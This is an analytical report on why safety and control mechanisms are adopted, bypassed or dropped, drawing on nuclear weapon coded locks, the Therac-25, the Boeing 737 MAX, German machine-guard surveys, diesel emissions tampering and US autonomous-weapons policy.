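According to Blair, the bombs carried by strategic bombers had locks that were active in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert, they set those locks to zeros and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. A bomb stolen from an alert bomber would therefore have had no lock protecting it. Blair's account corrects Schlosser, who writes that the Air Force put the lock on the aircraft and not inside the bombs.

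Submarines were the last to get a use control system, which Bellovin dates to 1997. The launch order now includes the combination to a safe that holds a firing key, and nobody on board knows the combination beforehand.

Difficulty communicating with submarines is the most likely reason for the wait. Missile submarines were meant to retaliate after an attack that might have destroyed whoever was supposed to send the code. The radio signal that reached deeply submerged submarines carried about one bit a minute, so a 12-digit code would have taken about 40 minutes unless the submarine came up to use a faster channel. The original reason for locks was also weaker at sea, where no ally shared custody and an enemy army couldn't overrun the weapons.

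As a safeguard, the Navy's safety officials insisted for years on a removable part that the local commander could hold until it was time to use the weapon. Stevens writes that the time needed to put the part back eventually became intolerable for submarine missiles.

### The eight zeros

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, had strong reasons to dislike waiting for a code. The Air Force wanted missiles it could launch within minutes, and the National Security Archive says the Minuteman embodied that idea. Declassified studies that Schlosser obtained also concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending orders. If only those leaders had the unlock codes, the same attack would have left SAC unable to launch its missiles.

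There were also reasons to want locks on SAC's weapons. Its commander during the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power, believed he could order a launch if he lost contact with Kennedy. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Power and used to worry that Power "was not stable".

The best-known accusation against SAC came from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later ran a defence research centre, in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004). Blair asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, about the locks on the missiles. McNamara was confident that he had had them installed. Blair told him that SAC had set them all to zeros, and that crews following the launch checklist had to make sure nobody had dialled in anything else. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

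Congress later asked the Air Force whether this was true. The Air Force answered that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command.

Blair's memory is limited evidence. The National Park Service gives his Air Force service as 1972 to 1974, so he can't have seen what crews did in the 1960s. But Blair (2015) answered the denial with the Air Force's own documents:

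- The Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 has a picture of a panel with eight dials, all at zero. It states that they "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist tells a crew member to turn the enable switch and has no step for entering a code.
- SAC's official history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enable code from the underground launch centres and end their "independent launch capability". From then on, crews would receive an unlock code with the launch order.
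- The manual of March 1978 shows a new panel and adds a step to the checklist: "Insert unlock code".

These documents confirm Blair's more important claim, that before the change in 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without a code from anyone outside the launch centre. The Air Force told Congress about the later procedure but, according to Blair, didn't mention that it had replaced an earlier one.

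It is less certain that the zeros were the code. The 1973 manual also states that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The equipment may therefore have stored a separate code, with zeros as the resting position of the dials. In that case the Air Force's denial would be literally true but misleading, since the crew could release the stored code by turning a switch. But Blair insists that the missiles would not have accepted a launch command with the dials at any other setting.

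SAC's motive is harder to establish. Blair's 2004 column cites no document showing that SAC decided to defeat McNamara's locks. Kennedy's 1962 order didn't cover the Minuteman, but an August 1963 memorandum titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman" shows that officials had at least considered a lock for it.

Even with the code set to zeros, one officer could not start a war alone. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, explains that both members of a crew must turn their keys and switches together, and that a launch requires votes from two crews. Blair's 2014 review describes an exception in which a single crew's vote will launch all 50 missiles in a squadron after a delay of at least 30 minutes, if no surviving crew vetoes it. Safety therefore depended on the people in the launch centres, but Blair writes that crews often slept on duty, in violation of the rule that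 two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons.

This helps explain why SAC finally accepted an external code. Blair's 2004 column gives the impression that his warnings about terrorists contributed to the change. The SAC history, written at the time, links it to a programme nicknamed Rivet Save. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on alert more often, so SAC wanted to let one member sleep during the shift. That was acceptable only if the officer who stayed awake couldn't launch alone. The lock replaced a more expensive safeguard, and it added little delay because the code came in a message that the crew had to wait for anyway.

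### Safer detonation systems and the Drell panel

Accidents influenced detonation safety much more than they influenced locks. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. Sandia had already designed a change that would have improved how such bombs responded to a crash, but the Air Force had not yet installed the kits. After the accident, bombs of that type stayed off duty until they had the change. Stevens knew of no routine procedure, then or later, for checking that safety changes reached the weapons on time.

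In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft above Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and the clean-up removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland and the conventional explosive in all four of its bombs detonated, but neither accident produced a nuclear explosion.

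The absence of accidental nuclear detonations was weak evidence that the weapons were safe. Blair's review cites a document, found by Schlosser, that lists at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Stevens notes that the requirements for the earliest sealed weapons allowed a chance of accidental detonation between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. If each of the 1,200 weapons had faced a 1-in-20,000 chance, the chance of at least one detonation would have been about 6 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent if each had faced a one-in-a-million chance. Most of the incidents were probably much too minor to carry such a risk, but the example shows that a military could run the higher risk for years without a detonation.

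In March 1968, two months after Thule, the Pentagon issued new numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation, and Sandia soon had a department for nuclear weapon safety. Its engineers studied how fire and impact affected the weapons. Earlier designers had often relied on the accident itself to make a weapon safe, assuming, for example, that a fire would melt the solder harmlessly. The new approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety, used strong and weak links so that safety no longer depended on luck.

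Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and reviewed the existing stockpile. In 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote a letter questioning the safety of older bombs and missiles on aircraft ready for immediate take-off. The first bombs with the new system entered service in 1976, but older weapons stayed on alert. By 1990 Sandia's engineers had given their "burned board" briefings about the danger to more than 5,000 people.

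A chart that Peurifoy used in briefings lists 14 considerations in the design of a nuclear weapon system. Safety, security and control are three of them, and the others include effectiveness, survivability, training and reaction time. An officer could oppose the engineers on a safety improvement without being careless, by giving more weight to another item on the list.

Installing the new system didn't guarantee its use. One version of the B61 bomb had a strong link that needed a special signal, which the ageing F-4 fighters assigned to NATO couldn't send in flight. The ground crew could send the signal when they loaded the bomb, or use a switch on its case to bypass the strong link. Stevens wanted the crew to send the signal as late as possible, when they entered the code for the lock. The Air Force chose the bypass instead, so these bombs stood on peacetime alert without one of their two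 protections against accidental detonation.

In September 1980 a B-52 on alert caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. A few days later a worker near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Even so, the short-range attack missile, an older weapon that worried Peurifoy, stayed on alert bombers for almost ten more years. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the energy secretary. The *Washington Post* published the story in 1990, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert that June, 16 years after Fowler's letter.

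The House Armed Services Committee also appointed three physicists, under Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of the stockpile. Their report of December 1990 gave the engineers outside support that the services couldn't dismiss as a laboratory promoting its own products. It recommended the enhanced system for every weapon. For weapons carried by aircraft, it also recommended the safer explosive, which the Navy had rejected for the W-88, and a fire-resistant casing around the plutonium. In 1991 the Defense and Energy departments issued a joint policy statement on weapon safety and control.

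The panel's effect on the weapons is harder to separate from the end of the Cold War. Cheney had acted before the panel reported. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert, which removed much of the danger without redesigning the weapons, and the United States soon retired thousands of older ones. Elliott's list of the 2005 stockpile includes only two types with both the safer explosive and the fire-resistant casing. The W62, a Minuteman warhead, still lacked the enhanced detonation system.

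### Britain's refusal of coded locks

Britain considered coded locks but rejected them. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended them to the defence secretary, Denis Healey. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported this from official files in 2007. It also showed that crews armed the Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, which left service in 1998, with a key like a bicycle lock's.

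British submarine crews can still fire without a code from shore. Several people have to act together, and the prime minister leaves a sealed letter on board with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* calls this kind of arrangement delegative control, because civilians rely on officers to obey. Under assertive control, civilians also have a way to stop officers from firing, such as a code.

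A small country that a few weapons could devastate has more to lose if its leaders are killed and the codes are lost with them. The British objection also resembled the American one, as officers in both countries found locks insulting. But Britain had no allies holding its weapons and no Congress threatening to intervene. No unauthorised British launch has occurred, but none occurred with American missiles before 1977 either.

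Bellovin reports that the Soviet Union declined an American offer of lock technology in 1971, preferring to have the military, the KGB and a political officer watch one another. Russia has since installed locks.

### Why the locks lasted

A presidential order was most effective where it named the weapons and came with money. Kennedy's order did both for NATO, and he had support from a congressional committee that controlled nuclear legislation. The order didn't cover the Minuteman, which kept its all-zero code for another 15 years. Even in NATO, the order was not fully carried out, as Schlesinger found in 1974.

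The locks also depended on someone designing them before the military asked. In 1952 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed over who should develop which parts of a weapon. Stevens credits Sandia's president, Donald Quarles, with keeping the electrical system in civilian hands. Otherwise Sandia would have lost the arming circuits, where the locks and safety switches later went. Because Sandia kept those circuits, it had a working coded switch to show when Congress became worried, and the first kits for missiles were ready about seven months after the funding arrived.

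Having a separate laboratory work on safety also had limits. Sandia's representative could advise the military's safety studies but had no formal vote, and the Air Force could still bypass the strong link on the B61. Sandia's own project teams sometimes resisted, and many resented the intrusion on their designs when management ordered them to add environmental sensors in 1959. People called the sensors "goofproofers", and Stevens heard that someone had bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel.

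Locks lasted longest where they burdened users little or benefited them. In Europe they let commanders move weapons forward, and in the Minuteman force they let SAC employ fewer crews. The Navy's removable part took time to replace and had no benefit for commanders, and the Navy dropped it from submarine missiles. Technical progress also helped keep locks in use. Crews had to open the earliest missile locks on the ground, but later versions on aircraft could accept a code from the cockpit.

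Accidents did more to encourage the use of strong links than of locks. Elliott concludes that several safety features came from the accidents of the 1960s, while most control features came from political concerns such as weapons on foreign soil. Even for detonation safety, accidents weren't always enough. The accidents at Palomares and Thule led to new standards for new designs, but taking an old missile off alert required years of briefings and the involvement of a senator and a newspaper.

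### What the archives leave out

Stevens had written about the Goldsboro accident in a classified version of his history. While he was drafting it, new rules made any detail beyond an approved official summary secret. The public version therefore contains the official paragraph and a note that he can't comment on how the bomb parts behaved.

Manuals and orders record what crews were supposed to do. Blair could describe the sleeping launch officers because he had been one of the crew, and similar habits elsewhere may have left no record. A Freedom of Information Act request produced a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. Some were intentional violations of safety rules, but most were probably minor. The list also leaves out any incidents that went unreported.

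Evidence of a lock's benefits is even harder to find in the files than evidence of its drawbacks. Neither Blair nor Bellovin cites a case in which a lock stopped someone from using a nuclear weapon. There may have been no attempts, the locks may have discouraged them, or the records may still be secret. There is also no case of a lock blocking an authorized launch, because no US president has ever sent a nuclear launch order to crews who needed a code to carry it out.

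## Accident investigations and surveys of bypassed safeguards in industry

The effects of missing safeguards are better documented in industry than in the nuclear archives, because people have died after companies left safeguards out, and investigators could then read the lawsuits, contracts and regulators' letters. The investigators usually found it easier to establish which safeguard was missing than why it was missing.

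### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on lawsuits and government files.

The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a filter then spread and weakened the radiation. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

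The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, and its computer only added convenience. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware interlocks. One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing parts of an earlier machine's software.

After the Therac-25 accidents, people found related errors in the Therac-20's software. The errors had injured nobody because the Therac-20's interlocks stopped the machine from acting on them. Accident researchers rarely get such a close comparison, although the two machines also differed in other ways.

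Cost and competition may have influenced AECL's decision, but the evidence is thin. Leveson and Turner observe that companies in general were deciding that hardware interlocks were "not worth the expense", or were trusting software more, but they cite no AECL document that gives either reason. AECL and its French partner did cite competitive pressures in 1981, but to explain why they weren't renewing their cooperation agreement. Leveson later notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so information about AECL's management is incomplete.

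AECL's confidence in its software is much better documented. Its March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. An engineer who believed that number would have seen a hardware interlock as an expense with no benefit, even if AECL had no competitors.

AECL's response to the early accidents is more damaging. In July 1985 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". As usual, the operator pressed the key to proceed, four times in all. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

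AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it couldn't reproduce the fault, and said its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The clinic's consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for one that November, but AECL did not install it. The bureau also wanted certain faults to end the treatment, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing a single key. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could do so from five to three.

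Four of the six overdoses came after the bureau's letter. When hospitals in Washington state and Texas reported suspected overdoses in early 1986, AECL told both that an overdose was impossible. The evidence shows that the company resisted an interlock when a regulator asked for one, but not whether it was protecting its budget or sincerely thought the interlock unnecessary.

Early operators also complained that typing in a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key, which played a part in several of the accidents. The machine stopped so often that operators grew used to its warnings. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them.

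In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities told hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. Only 11 of the machines were in use, and AECL had to add hardware safeguards against software errors. The lesson did not spread far. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

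Competition is much easier to find in the history of the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. The following summer, American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing then dropped the idea of an entirely new plane and chose to put larger engines on the 737, a quicker and cheaper option.

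The new engines on Boeing's 737 MAX changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed after a false reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

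Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so Boeing could have owed about $150 million.

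The contract is unusually direct evidence of motive because it put a price on a safety constraint before anyone knew whether regulators would impose it. It also gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, since regulators might have required more training for a prominent new system. The committee found that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots and withheld crucial information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

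It is less certain why Boeing relied on one sensor. A second would have let MCAS detect a false reading, but Boeing may have wanted to avoid designing a way to handle disagreements between the two, and perhaps adding a warning that pilots had to learn. But its engineers had also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement within seconds, and on that assumption the rules allowed a single sensor. As with the Therac-25, a mistaken belief about the danger could have led to the same design without pressure from a rival.

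The committee blamed other factors besides competition. The summary in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among five main factors, followed by faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment. Democratic staff wrote the report and drew on whistleblowers for its account of schedule pressure. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". A contract term is harder to dismiss as partisan than testimony about the atmosphere in an office.

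The FAA restored both missing safeguards when it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS had to compare the two sensors, and pilots had to train in a simulator. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Under the act, the FAA also approves the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and their managers may not interfere with them.

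The same law gave manufacturers two years before new airliners would need a more modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by the deadline. It argued that pilots were safer with the same cockpit across the family, and its chief executive said Boeing might cancel the larger version. Congress exempted both in December 2022, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the MAX. Boeing's argument for a common cockpit has some merit, but the same argument had made simulator training unwelcome.

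### What investigators never see

Accident investigators study only workplaces where an accident has already happened, so their cases are a biased sample. If 1,000 factories disable an interlock and 1 percent of them have a serious accident in a given year, investigators will write ten reports, all describing a disabled interlock. If the risk were 10 percent, they would write 100 similar reports. The risk can't be worked out from the reports alone, because they leave out the factories that disabled an interlock and had no accident.

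Accident investigations leave out factories that had no accident. Some of these may have removed an interlock and worked faster for decades without hurting anyone, while others may have kept theirs and lost business to a less careful rival. Such cases matter for judging whether safety constraints are often a needless handicap.

Both machines seemed safe for a time. Other Therac-25s had been running for about two years, apparently without incident, before the first overdose. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, and a different crew landed it safely.

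Many accidents also go unrecorded. Leveson and Turner cite a government study from the 1980s which concluded that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving those devices in hospitals. Hospitals did not have to report such incidents at the time of the overdoses, but Congress made reporting mandatory in 1990.

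Estimating how often people remove safeguards requires a sample that wasn't selected because of accidents. Statistical studies of liability can compare many firms at once, but the main evidence of removal comes from surveys and sales records.

### Machine guards in German factories

The best-known survey comes from Germany's accident insurers, which pay for workplace injuries and inspect workplaces. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) studied interlocked doors and other machine guards in metalworking. People often cite it as proof that workers had bypassed 37 percent of the guards.

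The famous figure of about 37 percent comes from people's estimates, not a count of bypassed guards. In 2004 the team collected questionnaires from 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists and the rest mostly attending the insurers' training courses. The questionnaire, published by the insurers' umbrella body DGUV, asked what percentage of protective devices were "in your opinion" permanently bypassed, and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.1 and 22.7 percent, which add up to the famous figure. Individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for temporary bypassing. Safety specialists employed by firms gave lower estimates, totalling about 32 percent.

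Between 2020 and 2022 the insurers ran another survey, this time online. Like the 2006 study, it measured only opinions. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, which reports the results, nevertheless describes the 2006 study as showing that more than a third of guards were bypassed.

| | 2004 questionnaires | 2020–22 online survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | Several |
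| Unit | Protective devices | Machines |
| Permanently bypassed | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Temporarily bypassed | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

Bypassing may have become less common, and 57 percent of respondents to the later survey thought it had over the previous decade. But the two surveys had different questions and different respondents. Some respondents to the second were recruited through trade fairs and social media, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject. The estimate for woodworking and metalworking alone was 29.6 percent.

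The second part of the 2006 study is more useful for understanding motives. During routine visits, inspectors filled in a detailed form whenever they found a bypassed guard or staff told them about one, covering 202 machines in all. This sample can't show how common bypassing is either, since every machine in it had a bypassed guard, but at least it did not start from accidents. Inspectors knew of 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the machines, some of which may have had other causes, but most of the machines had no known accident.

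That may be why the operators weren't worried. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. DGUV attributes the gap to experience, since someone who has bypassed a guard many times without injury comes to think that doing so is harmless. That experience was good evidence that an accident was unlikely on any given day, but much weaker evidence about the risk over a career.

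Saving time was the most common motive. In the general questionnaire, 43 percent of the reasons given concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. About a quarter of the operators who described a benefit mentioned faster work and higher productivity, and others wanted to see the workpiece more clearly. Only 68 people estimated how much longer it would take to clear a fault with the guard in place. Their answers averaged 59 percent and ranged from 0 to 600 percent. Disabling the guard took about 12 minutes.

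Some of the guards were poorly suited to the work. Among machines whose guards people had bypassed for setting up or for automatic running, about 30 to 40 percent had no safe way to do that job with the guard working. About 9 percent of the operators' answers described the bypass as necessary for the work. Punishing operators in such cases would only make the job harder, but a better machine would remove the incentive to bypass the guard. It could, for example, have a slow mode for watching the tool with the door open.

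Workers bypassed guards partly for the firm's benefit. The 202 forms included a question about whether the bypass benefited the firm, and 83 percent of the answers were yes, although inspectors sometimes answered for operators they couldn't interview. Management tolerated bypassing in about 60 percent of cases and expected it in 14 percent. Pay depended on output in 28 percent of cases. In ten cases, the manufacturer had supplied the means of bypassing the guard with the machine.

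Managers' attitudes seem to matter a great deal. In the newer survey, respondents whose supervisors had known of a bypass estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 23 percent where supervisors had not. The figure was 37 percent in firms with fewer than 50 workers and 23 percent in large firms. Small firms may be under more competitive pressure, or they may just have fewer safety staff. Neither survey included questions about rivals, so the link between bypassing and competition is a plausible inference from the value of time.

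How much harm bypassing causes is also uncertain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French occupational safety body, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed guards and links the number to the newer survey. The survey's published results do not include a count of injuries, but about a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing at a workplace they were responsible for.

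### Diesel trucks without emissions controls

While a machine guard mostly protects the person who disables it, emissions controls on a diesel truck protect everyone else. They are therefore a better test of what people do when a constraint burdens them and benefits strangers. The controls filter soot and break down nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. US law bans both removing them and selling parts meant to defeat them.

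The usual method is a "delete tune", a software file that reprograms the engine to run without its emissions controls and keeps the warning light off. Sellers distribute these files much as people share uncensored AI models, but a typical tune works on only one vehicle at a time. This restriction let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate the number of altered trucks from sales records. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) counts each delete tune or device sold by 26 companies under investigation as one truck.

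The agency estimated that more than 550,000 diesel pickups had been altered over about a decade, roughly 15 percent of those originally sold with emissions controls. It expected these trucks to emit 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, as much as 9 million additional legal pickups would produce.

The report states that it does not estimate how common tampering is nationally. It covers one class of large pickup, and only companies that investigators had already found. Counting sellers who escaped notice would raise the figure, and excluding buyers who never installed the product would lower it, though the agency considered it safe to assume that each sale meant one altered truck. The 15 percent is therefore closer to a minimum than to an average for all diesel vehicles, which could be higher or lower.

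Some owners removed the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, and others wanted more power or better fuel economy. A haulage firm that removes its controls can undercut one that doesn't, but the report doesn't separate businesses from hobbyists. Since the 1980s, manufacturers had more than doubled the standard power of diesel pickups while reducing nitrogen oxides about fiftyfold. The remaining disadvantage of the controls was mainly upkeep, along with any extra power owners gave up by complying with the limits.

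EPA concentrated on sellers because one company might supply thousands of trucks. From fiscal year 2020 to 2023, it concluded 172 civil cases with penalties totaling $55.5 million, an average of about $320,000 per case. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which led to a total of 54 months of incarceration. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 per device, so a company that had sold 10,000 devices could in theory have owed $48 million.

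These cases stopped some large sellers, but the agency hasn't published a later estimate that would show whether fewer people now remove the controls. A drop in known sales could also mean that the trade was better hidden. The 2020 report already described parts of the industry as secretive, with business records that didn't reflect what they sold.

Enforcement then weakened when the EPA dropped defeat devices from its national priorities for 2024 to 2027 and went back to treating them as a routine matter. In SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List*, SEMA, the trade group for car parts makers, welcomed the change as recognition of the industry's progress on compliance.

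In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges for tampering with the diagnostic systems that monitor vehicle emissions, and told prosecutors to drop pending cases. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) describes this as a reversal after years of prosecutions. The department's stated reasons included using resources efficiently and avoiding "overcriminalization". CBS News reports that a new legal argument, raised in a convicted shop owner's appeal, had helped change a senior official's mind. President Trump had also pardoned a diesel mechanic convicted of removing emissions controls.

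The change also helped companies that courts had already punished. In March 2026 a judge ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a large seller of aftermarket parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose the request, according to the company's law firm, Sidley (2026). Selling the kits is still illegal and can bring civil penalties, but sellers no longer risk prison for this kind of tampering.

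In July 2026 the EPA proposed abolishing an interlock that truck makers install themselves. Many diesel engines need a fluid that helps break down nitrogen oxides, and when it runs out, the interlock gradually reduces the engine's power until the driver refills the tank. A faulty sensor can cause the same slowdown in a truck with plenty of fluid and strand the driver. *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026), an article for truck fleet managers, calls the existing requirement "troublesome".

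Environmental groups answered in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the slowdown is the main reason drivers keep the fluid topped up. They calculate that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, these vehicles' total nitrogen oxide emissions between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38 percent. The 2 percent is an assumption, and the groups oppose the proposal, but they point out that the agency made no estimate of its own. More reliable sensors might address the drivers' complaint without removing the interlock. *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) reported that fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November.

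## Human control of weapons: official rules, negotiations and battlefield reports

Human control of weapons is a rule about what a person must be able to decide, and a soldier can comply by studying a target for an hour or by glancing at a screen. The rule is usually not backed by a mechanism such as a coded lock or an interlock, which stops operators whether or not they agree with it.

The military case against the rule is mostly about time and communications. People take seconds or minutes to decide, can watch only a few weapons at once, and need a working link to distant weapons. A force without these limits may beat one that has them, but the size of the advantage depends on which decision the machine takes over. A machine that steers a drone into a tank the pilot has already picked takes over much less than one that picks the tank.

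### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The two versions are reliable evidence of what the policy requires, but not of what units do in the field.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not, so a missile sent to find and hit any tank of that model is autonomous. The same missile could fall into either category depending on how a crew uses it. A homing missile that locks on after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen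 targets will be in view when the seeker switches on.

The directive bans neither kind of weapon. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the 2012 version didn't require a "human in the loop" either, and that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A commander who switches on a weapon for one hour in one valley has made a judgment about force, even if nobody approves each shot.

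More specific rules require such a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request input from an operator. Operators must have clear ways to turn its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and after later changes they must check that its critical safety features still work.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they check the design, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters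 service, they check the test results, the training and the final legal review. If later changes to the algorithms, missions or targets go beyond what the officials approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed craft or deployed uncrewed craft against equipment such as incoming missiles;
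- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which in the 2012 text included some electronic attack.

For bases and crewed craft, the exemption covers sudden attacks and attacks by many weapons at once. Waiting for a person to respond is most likely to get a base or craft hit in these cases, so the policy already allows for the best military argument against human control.

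The directive also addresses the always/never problem that nuclear weapon designers face. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Wars produce urgent needs, so the review is easiest to skip when the pressure to use a weapon is greatest. Congress has made waivers more visible. LawAI, a legal research group, lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes a provision that requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about a waiver, and the reason for it, within 30 days.

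### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Some of the smaller changes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) matter for how the policy works under pressure:

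| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft loses its link | Must not attack targets that no operator selected | No separate rule, but a weapon designed to do so counts as autonomous |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | May defend crewed bases and craft, and may not select people as targets | May also defend uncrewed craft, and may select only equipment as targets |
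| Urgent waiver | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception, though other rules still require a legal review |

The rule about lost links is the most relevant to current wars, because jamming now routinely cuts drones off from their operators. Senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside the rule, but it gave designers a clear default that a drone doesn't look for new targets after losing contact. The 2023 text replaces that default with the judgment of three senior officials, who must review any drone designed to look for new targets after losing contact, unless an exemption applies.

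Outsiders can't tell how strict those officials are. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. So critics who call the review a bottleneck and supporters who call it a safeguard both lack public figures on how long it takes or how many weapons have failed it.

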